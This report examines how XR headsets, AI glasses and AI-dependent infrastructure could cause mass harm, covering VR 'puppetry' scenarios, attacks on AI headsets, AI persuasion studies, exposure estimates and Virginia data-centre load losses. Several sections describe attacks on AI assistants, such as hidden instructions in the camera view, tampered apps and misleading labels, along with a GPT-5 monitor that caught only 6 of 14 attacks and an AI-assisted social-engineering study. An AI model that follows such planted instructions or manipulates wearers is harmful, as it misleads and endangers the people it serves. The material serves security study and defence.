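Ethics committees would not allow an experiment that sends people down a staircase, so *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (Tseng, Bonnail and colleagues, 2022) relied on two workshops. Eight researchers and designers imagined ways VR could injure its user 10 to 20 years from now. They produced 19 scenarios, with outcomes from eye strain to death. Falls and punches were the most common injuries.

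Seven scenarios involved steering the user's walk or reach, which the researchers call "puppetry". Others relied on a mismatch between the virtual scene and the room. A headset might show a chair where there is none, hide an open window, or display a passer-by as an enemy for the player to hit. In the last case, the person hurt isn't wearing a headset.

The methods behind these scenarios have good uses. "Redirected walking", for example, turns the virtual scene slightly so that people can explore a large virtual place inside a small room. Similar techniques can reduce fatigue or let one physical object stand in for several virtual ones. Only one of the published techniques that Tseng and colleagues picked as examples came with a warning about the safety of steering people in the real world.

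To show that the danger was not just speculative, the researchers built two small VR programs based on published research. One could make users miss a step, and the other could make them hit their own headset with the controller. Because of the risk of injury, they did not test either program on volunteers, so the programs show what software can do but not how often it would hurt people. The researchers acknowledge that the workshops cannot provide that probability either.

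Some harm occurs without an attacker. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links ordinary applications such as Pokémon Go, a phone game that places virtual creatures in real streets, to injuries and death.

### What AI-equipped devices got wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested products and prototypes in which an AI model decides what the wearer sees or hears. They assumed that an attacker had either slipped a harmful component into an app or changed something in the wearer's surroundings. They obtained the following results on four systems:

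- On a Meta Quest 3 headset using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, a user who asked the way to a door on the left was directed away from it. Other questions produced an advertisement or an irrelevant story.
- Ray-Ban Meta glasses gave false nutritional information about a packet of biscuits that carried a misleading sticker.
- XR-Objects, a Google prototype that labels the things in view, displayed a price of $9,999 for a drink. It also gave false calorie counts and stated that a product contained no allergens.
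- LLMR, a Microsoft system that creates virtual objects on request, ran on a HoloLens 2 headset. It produced an invisible object that blocked the user's controls, deleted other objects from the scene and exposed the wearer's location.

These experiments show that a failure is possible, but they do not measure how often it happens. The study did not measure whether a person told that food is free of allergens would eat it or read the packet.

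The results most relevant to accidents came from scenes that nobody had tampered with. When asked how to clean a pile of dirty dishes that included a mobile phone, the Ray-Ban glasses gave washing instructions without mentioning the phone. When asked how long to microwave a bowl with a metal spoon in it, they recommended one to two minutes, although the bowl contained no food. GPT-4o on the Quest headset did warn about metal in the microwave, but it missed the phone. Newer models may do better on both scenes. Such errors are familiar in language models, but a wearer with wet hands and no screen to consult is more likely to act on them immediately.

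A second model did not work well as a check. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to look for malicious instructions to LLMR and for malicious code in LLMR's output. It detected 6 of 14 attacks, even when a warning about either the instruction or the code counted as a detection.

### When the wearer and the model see different things

An AI assistant can also give bad advice because the image it receives differs from what the wearer sees. Many XR systems send the model a screenshot and treat it as the wearer's view. Xiu measured the difference on a Meta Quest 3 by sitting in front of a whiteboard grid and noting which points were visible through the headset. The screenshot was a wide rectangle, while the visible area was roughly an ellipse.

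If S is everything in the screenshot and H is everything the human can see, there are three regions: what both can see (S ∩ H), what only the system can see (S \ H), and what only the human can see (H \ S). The corners of the screenshot fall mostly into the second region. Four staged scenes, each given to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, show how this could cause trouble:

| Scene | Where the difference lay | Result |
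|---|---|---|
| Road with a stop sign | A hidden instruction that only the system could see | The model named "the road intersection" as most relevant to safety, instead of the stop sign |
| Living-room table | A mock bank card that only the system could see | The model read out the card number |
| Kitchen with a knife | A stop sign that only the system could see | The model named the stop sign as the main safety concern and ignored the knife |
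| Advertising screen | Contact details that only the human could see | The model could not find them |

The failure in the kitchen scene didn't require an attacker. If an assistant talks about a stop sign its user can't see while a knife lies in front of them, it is useless, and it is hard for the user to correct because they have no way of knowing what went wrong.

The evidence is slight because Xiu was the only observer, used one headset, did not repeat the measurement, and chose scenes to illustrate the problem. The visible area varies with head shape and headset fit, so its size for other people is unknown.

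Xiu suggests that systems could crop or ignore whatever the wearer cannot see, which would protect privacy and block hidden instructions. But this could be a mistake for physical safety, because an assistant should mention a car approaching from outside the wearer's field of view. It may be better to keep the wider image and label which parts the wearer can see.

### Guidance that helps, and guidance that is wrong

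AR guidance could also prevent accidents. A mechanic who sees the next bolt highlighted does not have to keep turning from the engine to a manual, and a surgeon might benefit in the same way from a scan displayed over the patient. None of the security experiments tested whether guidance prevents accidents. Cheng and colleagues deliberately compared misleading content with no content, rather than with an overlay designed to help.

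The nearest evidence is a visual search experiment by Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), cited by Xiu, which tested imperfect cues in an AR headset. Its title describes the cues as "fast, accurate, but sometimes too-compelling support", which suggests that they help but also introduce a new kind of error, when people follow a wrong cue. Finding a target is only a small part of repairing an engine or operating on a patient, so the result does not establish that guidance reduces errors in maintenance, assembly or surgery. A good trial of those tasks would use a simulator or a dummy to compare the usual instructions with correct guidance and with guidance that contains a planted mistake. It would measure errors in the finished work as well as the time taken, because guidance could speed up a job but leave faults such as a loose bolt.

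All of these studies measure effects on one wearer at a time, so even a clear average benefit would not show how large a disaster could be. A player who walks into a wall does not normally make other players do so, so failures would seldom cascade from headset to headset. A large XR disaster would more probably be a common-cause failure, in which many people receive the same wrong output at once.

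AR guidance could reduce total errors and still make the worst day much worse. In an invented example, 1,000 technicians each do one job a day, 250 days a year, and make a mistake in 4% of jobs, or 40 mistakes a day and 10,000 a year. AR guidance cuts the rate to 1%, or 10 mistakes a day. Then, on one day, a faulty update shows everyone the same wrong step, and 70% follow it, roughly the share who obeyed the false green box. The year's total still falls from 10,000 to about 3,200, but about 700 of those mistakes happen on the same day and involve the same part. If the company had first sent the update to 50 technicians and inspected their work, the fault would have caused about 35 mistakes.

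## Persuasion through AI glasses and the question of scale

In the example of the 1,000 technicians, a faulty update misleads everyone by accident. Someone who controls the software in AI glasses could also mislead wearers on purpose, to sell them something, win their votes or defraud them. Rosenberg thinks this could become the most effective form of manipulation ever developed. He is mainly concerned with its effect on each wearer, but the size of a possible disaster also depends on how many wearers one system can influence at once.

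### Rosenberg's argument

Rosenberg's first premise is that people accept well-placed virtual content as part of the real world. He bases this on "distal attribution", the brain's tendency to treat a sensation as a feature of the outside world. A hiker who pushes a walking stick into mud feels the change in the hand, but perceives soft ground at the tip of the stick and steps accordingly.

Rosenberg uses distal attribution to distinguish annotating a view from augmenting reality. A film on a wall may show people in a room, but viewers do not believe that the room extends into the wall. A line of text in smart glasses is likewise an annotation. A virtual book augments reality if it rests on the real desk, casts a shadow there and does not sink into the wood when the wearer puts it down. Rosenberg considers the Apple Vision Pro and Meta Quest 3 the first consumer devices to augment reality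 convincingly.

The second premise is that an AI system can perceive the wearer's surroundings and reactions. Cameras and microphones show it where the wearer is and who else is there. Tone of voice, gaze, pupil size and pulse could indicate how the wearer feels about what they see and hear. Today's popular glasses have cameras and microphones, but they would need more sensors to measure pupil size or pulse.

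The third premise is that the system can use those reactions to adjust its tactics repeatedly during the conversation. Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which keeps measuring a house's temperature and switching the heating on or off in response. In his example, the software adds a virtual couple to a coffeehouse while the wearer is looking elsewhere, and he overhears them praising their new car. When he loses interest in the car's sound system, they start to talk about its engine.

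Rosenberg adds that such a conversation would be very unequal. The system could record which tactics had worked on a person before, while that person might meet what seemed to be a different character each time and learn nothing about the system. People might also defer to an assistant they believed was smarter than they were.

He proposes several legal protections:

- a ban on feedback loops in which an AI agent optimises its persuasion of a person in real time;
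- a ban on virtual characters that copy the target's own face, voice, gestures or way of speaking to gain trust;
- a ban on storing records of wearers' behaviour, and limits on the use of data about their emotions;
- a rule that paid virtual objects and characters must look different from real ones, for example by glowing, and that the characters must announce when they are promoting something and for whom.

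The ban on feedback loops would be hard to define. A language tutor that slows down when a pupil looks confused also uses a feedback loop, and Rosenberg accepts that tutors and personal assistants could use some of the same techniques for good purposes. A regulator would therefore have to judge whose goal the system served, which is much harder to check than whether a virtual object glows.

Rosenberg reports no new experiment, and his premises do not all apply to the same products. Glasses without a display cannot show a virtual couple at the next table. But the second and third premises require only a camera, a microphone and a voice in the ear, so a weaker version of the argument applies to glasses that people already own. The first premise may also be stronger than necessary. In the headset experiment with the red and green boxes, most people obeyed a false signal even though they could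 see the real one behind it.

### Conversations with help from AR glasses

The SEAR study is the closest experiment to Rosenberg's feedback loop. Bi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering*, tested whether AI could help someone win a stranger's trust in order to exploit it. Unlike in Rosenberg's loop, the "attacker" wore the AR glasses, and the target needed no device. Software identified the target, drew on the target's public profile and suggested what the attacker should say next.

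The 60 participants, aged 23 to 62, took turns as attacker and target in simulated settings such as a coffee shop. Each took part in three kinds of conversation, making 180 in total. In the first, the attacker had no help. In the second, the attacker had the glasses and a multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text. In the third, the attacker also had a "social agent", which planned the conversation and adapted it to the target's replies.

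Participants then rated their experience and answered questions about what they would do next. For the full system, 76.7% called the experience "very good", compared with 46.7% for the version without the social agent. They also said they would do the following:

| Action | Definitely | Probably | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a photo link that the person sent by e-mail | 40% | 53.3% | 93.3% |
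| Add the person as a friend on a social app | 43.3% | 50% | 93.3% |
| Open a text message from the person | 45% | 46.7% | 91.7% |
| Answer a phone call from the person | 35% | 50% | 85% |

Participants only said what they would be willing to do, and nobody sent them a link to see whether they would open it. *SEAR* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the dataset, describes the answers as "action intentions" but also misleadingly summarises them as "93.3% phishing link clicks". Most people would probably agree to open a photo from someone after a pleasant conversation even without AI.

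The study therefore needed to compare these answers with answers given after an unaided conversation, but Bi and colleagues report no such figure alongside the 93.3%. If 90% of people would have opened the link anyway, the glasses added very little.

The results on trust have a similar weakness. Bi and colleagues report that 26.7% of participants gave the highest trust rating before the conversation and 76.7% gave one of the two highest afterwards. These figures use different cut-offs, so they do not show how much trust rose. The study shows that a person wearing AR glasses can use AI prompts in a live conversation without putting the other person off, but it does not show that the prompts make people easier to defraud.

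An attack of this kind also needs a human attacker for each conversation. It could harm people who have never bought a headset, but the number of attackers and the hours they could work would limit the number of victims, unlike in an attack that used Rosenberg's virtual characters.

### AI against expert persuaders

Much better evidence exists on whether AI can persuade people through text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it in a text chat with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral subject.

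The AI models moved opinions about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. The human persuaders all did worse than the models, although many could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
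| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, unlike the SEAR study, which measured stated intentions, but the stakes were small.

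The effects also faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new decision about donating was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation may therefore matter most when the person has to act soon, such as by voting the next day or sending money to a fraudster.

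Hackenburg and colleagues did not test XR, speech or any system that could see the other person's face. Their explanation for AI's advantage suggests that the advantage could shrink in glasses. The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Speech through glasses would be similarly limited. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to hear, and few people would listen to several replies that long while crossing a city.

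Even without that advantage, an assistant could be as persuasive as a champion debater, and a company could supply one to every wearer at once. These assistants could also talk to wearers every day, although Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow.

Neither set of experiments directly tests Rosenberg's third premise. A suitable test would compare what two groups bought, signed or gave after talking to the same spoken assistant, with the assistant able to detect reactions in only one group.

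### When individual harm becomes a mass event

Manipulation is a disaster in the sense used here only if many people receive the same harmful influence within a short time and act on it before anyone corrects it. If AI glasses persuade 100,000 people to buy overpriced cars over five years, the total loss may be large, but the losses are separate, and courts and regulators have time to notice them.

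When many people are misled at once, the harm can exceed the sum of their individual mistakes. If, on one afternoon, 200,000 customers hear the same false warning that their bank is failing, their withdrawals could make it fail, although one customer's withdrawal would do it no damage. Likewise, thousands of drivers following the same bad evacuation route could block it for ambulances, whereas a single driver would only lose time.

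Rosenberg expects AI to tailor its messages to each person, so a campaign could pursue one goal through a different conversation with each wearer. This would still be a common-cause failure, because one decision by whoever controls the system would shape all the conversations. It could also be harder to detect than a faulty message that everyone sees, because two people standing side by side might see different virtual content and have no reason to compare what they saw.

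### How many people own these devices

Manufacturers shipped 4.2 million AI glasses in the first half of 2026, and 3.4 million of them (81.3%) were Meta's, according to the technology research firm Omdia (2026). Omdia estimates that shipments grew 127% from the first half of 2025, while Counterpoint's figure, reported in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026), is 263%. The firms presumably count different products or started from different estimates for 2025. IDC counted 3.547 million units of "smart eyewear" in the second quarter alone, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026).

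Growth appears to have slowed since then. Sales of the glasses that EssilorLuxottica makes with Meta grew more slowly in the third quarter than earlier in the year (Lo Nostro, 2026, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*). Consumers in China bought 240,000 AI and AR devices that quarter, 10% more than a year earlier (观点网, 2026, *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%*). Only 22% of those were AI glasses without a display, so Chinese buyers are much more likely than others to choose devices that can alter what they see.

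Sales of the headsets that Rosenberg considers most convincing are falling. Shipments of Meta's Quest line fell 42.3% in 2025, according to IT-Online's *Smart glasses redefine XR market* (2026), and overall VR shipments fell 17% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Intelligent eyewear market sees opportunities* (2026). IDC expects glasses with displays to outsell VR and mixed reality headsets by 2027. For now, most of the growth is in devices that can watch and talk to the wearer but cannot show virtual objects.

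All these figures count shipments or sales, so the number of glasses in use requires an estimate:

- IDC counted 2.7 million glasses without displays in 2024, as reported in Computer Weekly's *XR market rewriting its own rules as smart glasses use surges* (2026).
- Omdia's growth rate implies about 1.9 million AI glasses in the first half of 2025.
- FutureFive reports that shipments of glasses without displays rose 22% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Applied to Omdia's total, this suggests about 3.4 million in the second half of 2025.

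Adding the 4.2 million from the first half of 2026 gives roughly 12 million pairs since the start of 2024. If Meta made about 80% of them throughout, it made about 10 million.

### An estimate of mass exposure

A rough estimate of how many people could act on one faulty or hostile output is:

people who act = devices in use × share that receive the output × share of those wearers who act on it

The values below are assumptions for a single event that affects one maker's glasses.

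| Quantity | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in use | 3 million (most owners have stopped wearing them) | 10 million (every pair is still in use) |
| Share that receive the output | 1% (the company catches the fault early, or few people ask the question that triggers it) | 50% (the fault lasts at least a day and affects ordinary use) |
| Share of wearers who act on it | 5% | 70% |
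| **People who act** | **1,500** | **3.5 million** |

The low and high values for the share of people who act are loosely based on two experiments, neither of which used AI glasses. In Hackenburg's donation test, the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with professional canvassers. That figure is only a rough guide to the low value, because it compares AI with human persuaders rather than with no persuasion. In the headset experiment, about 70% of people obeyed the false green signal. The low value suits an attempt to change someone's mind, and the high value suits a simple instruction that the wearer has no reason to question.

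The high result is more than 2,000 times the low one, so neither should be quoted as a forecast. The number of devices accounts for little of the difference, because its high value is only about three times its low value, while the share of wearers who receive the output differs by a factor of 50. Better sales figures would therefore improve the estimate much less than knowing how a company releases changes and how quickly it can withdraw them.

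Acting on an output also doesn't always lead to serious harm. If one action in 10,000 caused a serious injury, the high case would produce 350 injuries and the low case probably none. The rate could be much higher for people with allergies who acted on a false statement about allergens, and it would be almost zero for a bad restaurant recommendation.

### Reasons to expect less, and the reach of one update

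Ten million devices are few compared with the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps every day, a figure from TV-SHENJA's *Zuckerberg zbulon planet e Metës për inteligjencën artificiale*. Anyone who wanted to mislead as many people as possible would probably choose phones. But the number of glasses could grow quickly. IDC's forecasts for display-less glasses imply that about 100 million pairs would be shipped from 2026 to 2030 if shipments rise steadily. If one maker supplied 80% of them and people kept using them all, the high result would be about eight times as large.

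The same assistant can also run on both phones and glasses. TV-SHENJA reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada activated Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, within about six weeks of its launch. That matches the high estimate for the number of Meta's glasses in use. About a quarter of these users use Muse daily, and many connect it to their e-mail and calendars. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Muse would start to appear in the company's glasses the following month. A fault in Muse could then affect phones and glasses at the same time.

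Competition could limit the size of any one event. If five makers had equal shares, a fault in one maker's software would reach a fifth of wearers. Google plans to launch glasses with its Gemini AI by the end of 2026, and the three largest suppliers in China together have less than half of that market. But competing brands may still use the same software. Google offers Android XR to other manufacturers, including the Chinese company XREAL, so several brands could have the same flaw. The tests of correlated errors also found that models from different companies tend to share mistakes.

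Rival persuaders might cancel one another out, for example if both sides in an election use AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. They also warn that the companies that build the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their AI will argue for. This concern is greater for glasses, because the company that controls the device could also decide whose messages reach the wearer. Rivalry also offers little protection against false directions, because no opposing campaign is there to correct them.

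Wearers may also learn to distrust their glasses after a few false answers or hidden advertisements, and might then check what they hear or stop wearing the device. The evidence that this would protect them is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt lied to. They also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Distrust takes time to develop, so it would reduce the harm from a long campaign more than the harm from a sudden fault. It could also do harm if wearers start to ignore correct warnings.

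The best reply to these objections is that one software update can reach every device a maker has sold. In July 2024, a faulty security update crashed Windows computers around the world. With AI glasses, the company may not need to install anything on the device, because the model often runs on a remote server, and a change there can affect the answer to every wearer's next question. An attacker who gained control of that server would have the same reach as the company.

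The same connection lets the company withdraw a bad change from everyone at once, if someone notices it. Rosenberg's proposals would make virtual content easier to recognise or less persuasive, which would mainly reduce the share of wearers who act on a harmful output. To reduce the share who receive it, a company could release each change to 1% of devices and wait a day before releasing it to the rest. At the high values for devices in use and for the share who act, at most 70,000 people would act on a fault caught during that day, instead of 3.5 million. A staged release would work for changes to the model on the server as well as for updates to the glasses, but it would not stop an attacker who could skip the waiting period.

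## Data from infrastructure and workplaces that use AI

The estimate for AI glasses relied on guesses about how many people one fault would reach. Power companies can measure the reach of their own faults because they record demand and voltage from second to second. Records from northern Virginia give unusually detailed data on a large failure connected with AI, although the AI itself did not malfunction. At least three times between July 2024 and July 2026, a fault on a power line led many data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, to disconnect from the grid together.

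### AI that advises and AI that controls

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle to handle. They consider the stakes higher now. If an AI model fails at a bank, a customer may get an unnecessary fraud alert, but if an AI control system fails at a utility, customers may lose power or water.

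An AI system that "manages" a grid might forecast tomorrow's demand, recommend which line an operator should switch off, or switch the line off itself. A survey that recorded only whether a utility uses AI would not distinguish these uses, so it would reveal little about how much authority the AI has or how much the utility depends on it.

In 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and switches. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to have a safe way to continue operating if the AI fails. The guidance has no data on how many operators do either.

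Pendleton and colleagues argue that as AI gradually replaces workers, it will gain authority, infrastructure will rely on it more, and people will have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse a decision. They want operators to add safeguards now, before changes become too expensive or impractical.

### Dependence in both directions

AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps run, since data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. This mutual dependence could create the kind of loop that made failures sudden in the models of paired networks.

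In practice, data centres' dependence on the grid and utilities' dependence on AI are not equally strong. A data centre usually has batteries and generators, so it can lose its grid supply for a while without its users noticing. How well a utility would manage without AI depends on what the AI does and whether staff can take over.

The grid also depends on data centres as customers. Generators have to match demand from moment to moment, so a sudden loss of demand upsets the balance just as the loss of a power station does. Data centres in Virginia are now large enough for this to matter. According to slides from the utility Dominion Energy in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), data-centre demand is equal to 27% of the Dominion zone's previous peak. The regional grid operator, PJM, expects peak demand across its whole area to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and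 2030, 30 of them from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230,000-volt line against lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, reconstructs what happened next in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

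Many short circuits on power lines are brief, so automatic equipment disconnects a faulty line and then reconnects it. This fault was permanent, so every attempt to reconnect the line caused another short circuit. Nearby voltage fell six times, each time to between 25% and 40% of normal.

| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
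| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

The grid's protective equipment worked correctly each time. But about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, and all of it came from data centres. Their own equipment had moved them to backup power. NERC found three main patterns of behaviour:

- Some data centres switched to batteries during a dip and returned to the grid soon after the voltage recovered.
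- Others used a flywheel to keep the power on while a diesel engine started. These usually stay off the grid until someone reconnects them by hand.
- Some had a control that counts dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, it moves the data centre to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it.

The control that counts dips caused most of the disruption. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. Based on the recorded times, a control set to react after five dips in a minute would not have reacted, because no 60-second period contained more than four. A control set to four would have reacted about five seconds later than one set to three.

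With so much less demand, the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators disconnected voltage-supporting equipment. NERC concluded that neither change threatened the grid's reliability this time. It was concerned that grid companies plan for the sudden loss of large power stations but had not planned for losing so many customers at once.

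DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that about 60 data centres disconnected from the grid at the same time. This was mainly a common-cause failure, because most of them reacted to the same voltage dips under similar rules rather than bringing one another down. It also shows a weakness in fallbacks that the earlier examples did not. Backup power protected each data centre, but when they all switched to it at once, they passed the problem on to the grid.

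NERC's review does not report how much of the lost demand came from AI. Data centres also store files, process payments and run websites, so the 1,500 MW measures the exposure of the buildings where AI runs rather than the effect of AI alone.

### A larger loss two years later

On 22 July 2026, one of the wires on another 230,000-volt line in Dominion's area pulled out of its metal sleeve. Dominion's preliminary explanation is that badly tightened bolts made the sleeve overheat. About 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power within minutes, the largest such loss PJM has recorded. This was nearly 4% of PJM's demand and about 22% of demand in Dominion's zone.

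| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Return to the grid | Hours for about 1,260 MW | Within 30 minutes |

The second event had a higher peak, but the first may have been larger in total. If 1,260 MW of demand was missing for just two hours in 2024, the total was 2,520 MWh. The second event removed 3,800 MW for at most half an hour, which is no more than 1,900 MWh.

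PJM describes the 2026 event as two waves. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW left the grid first, which raised the voltage and led others drawing 1,099 MW to leave. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the reported total.) On this account, a common-cause failure set off a cascade. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 MW more, which is roughly equivalent to λ in the branching process.

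There is some doubt about the cause and timing of the second wave. Dominion's timeline puts the line's last two failed reconnections at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30, and the second wave at 07:57:40, so those extra faults could have contributed to it. But PJM's measurements in Wharton's slides show almost the whole loss by 07:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. The two companies may have used different measuring systems, but it would still be unwise to apply the 0.37 figure to other events.

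The rules allow operators 30 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand, and they did it within nine. Automatic equipment and staff brought the voltage down. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that such losses, along with large swings in data centres' power use, happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. In Virginia, staff could only correct the imbalance after it happened.

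### The same settings in different buildings

In the POWER Magazine article *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in his own name, argues that builders repeated the same electrical plans from campus to campus, and that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". The similarity had little to do with every data centre buying the same machine from one company. Each setting made sense for its own building, because switching to battery power costs an owner almost nothing, while losing a row of computers costs a great deal.

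NERC found that the buildings used several kinds of backup system, with many variations between suppliers. But the counting control works with both large central battery systems and small ones in each rack of computers, so buying different equipment would have given little protection if it all followed the same rule.

Market shares are therefore a limited measure of sameness. We can use them to estimate how many customers one supplier's failure might reach, but we could not have used them to predict that dozens of data centres would react to a third voltage dip. They can also miss a common supplier further up the supply chain. For example, two hospitals may buy AI services from rival companies that both rent computers from the same cloud provider.

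Pendleton and colleagues warned in 2024 that a handful of very large cloud companies hold much of the information and many of the systems that daily life depends on. They say several large outages have since demonstrated the risk of this concentration. Schön and colleagues add that these systemic risks are harder to manage because some AI models behave unpredictably. A customer may therefore not know which faults it shares with other customers until those faults appear.

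Geography can have a similar effect, because companies with different suppliers may still have computers on the same stretch of grid. Dominion claims in its slides that two clusters of data centres in northern Virginia process 70% of the world's internet traffic. It gives no source, so the figure deserves caution, but the clusters are large, with maximum demands of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW.

### What the regulator has required

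In its January 2025 review of the 2024 event, NERC asked whether it should regulate large electricity users. At the time, NERC's standards applied to companies that run the grid and power stations, but not to data centres. NERC advised grid companies to find out how large users would behave during a fault and to agree how quickly those users could reconnect, since thousands of megawatts of demand returning at once could cause a second disturbance.

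Advice did not achieve much. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert of 4 May 2026, reports that grid companies generally lacked adequate ways to deal with the risk. It was only the third alert at NERC's highest level in 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC set out seven "essential actions":

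1. Collect data on each data centre's equipment, settings and use, including whether it trains AI models.
2. Study how much demand could disappear during a fault, and what that would do to the grid.
3. Repeat the studies when a data centre grows, changes its settings or takes on different work.
4. Test each new site before normal operation, if possible with voltage 10% above and below normal.
5. Prevent ordinary faults from disconnecting data centres.
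6. Install recorders that capture what each site does during a fault.
7. Set up direct communication between grid operators and data centres.

The alert required grid companies to report on their progress by 3 August but carried no penalty for doing nothing. The fifth action's target does not count customers who disconnect themselves, as happened in Virginia. In those cases, NERC asks grid companies to work with data centres "where possible" on staying connected.

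On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year and a plan for further work by 1 March 2027 (FERC, 2026). Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the first draft standards had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October. In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the commission, Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

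PJM's filing includes requirements for large data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances ("ride-through"). NERC's first standards will deal mainly with connection requirements and data. According to Wharton's slides, NERC's minimum ride-through requirements will come in a later standard, expected in 2027. Texas already has ride-through rules, which took effect on 1 August 2026.

A large loss could also come partly from sites that are individually too small for NERC's rules to cover. An early draft covered sites of 20 MW or more, but the version that went to the final ballot starts at 50 MW. The loss in the 2024 event averaged only about 25 MW per data centre, though this average does not show how many would fall outside the rules, because several buildings can count as one site.

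Ride-through would reduce the risk to the grid by shifting some of it to the owners. Savalia explains that a disturbance would reach further into a building before its backup took over, and that some existing equipment cannot operate this way. PJM has seen a similar conflict with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and it introduced voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

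### Heavy tails and misleading averages

Utility records show why typical failures are a poor guide to the largest ones. In the 2018 analysis of power-line outages, the tendency to spread rose as a cascade went on. The results match a curve in which the chance of a cascade lasting exactly *k* generations is proportional to 1/*k*³. The table compares that curve with one in which the chance of continuing stays at its first-generation value of 17%.

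| | Curve that fits the records | Constant 17% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1.4 generations | 1.2 generations |
| Chance of reaching a tenth generation | About 1 in 220 | About 1 in 8 million |

The two curves have similar average cascade lengths, but a ten-generation cascade is nearly 40,000 times as likely on the first, a difference an engineer who knew only the averages would miss. The curves show how many times a failure spread but not how many customers lost power. A long cascade through lightly used lines may do less harm than one failure at a city's main substation.

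Losses from cyber incidents can be just as uneven. Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 incidents. In 990 of them, the company lost $50,000, in nine it lost $5 million, and in one it lost $1 billion. The average is about $1.1 million, although no company lost close to that amount. If the records ended a week before the largest incident, the average would be only about $95,000. An insurer that set its prices by that figure would collect less than a tenth of what it needed.

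This also makes it hard to tell whether the tail has grown. With a heavy tail, more incidents tend to produce a larger record loss even if nothing else changes. If the chance of losing more than a given sum halves whenever the sum doubles, ten times as many incidents will typically make the largest loss ten times as big. A record cyber loss could mean that attacks have become more damaging, or just that more companies are online. A better test is whether the share of incidents above a fixed size has risen.

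Losses of data-centre demand seem to be growing. The American Public Power Association, summarising NERC's findings, reports two losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW. According to Utility Dive, NERC put two losses in February 2025 at 1,800 MW and 428 MW. PJM puts its own February loss, probably the larger of these, at about 1,500 MW. The largest known loss rose by about 150% between July 2024 and July 2026, while record summer demand in Dominion's zone rose by only 9%.

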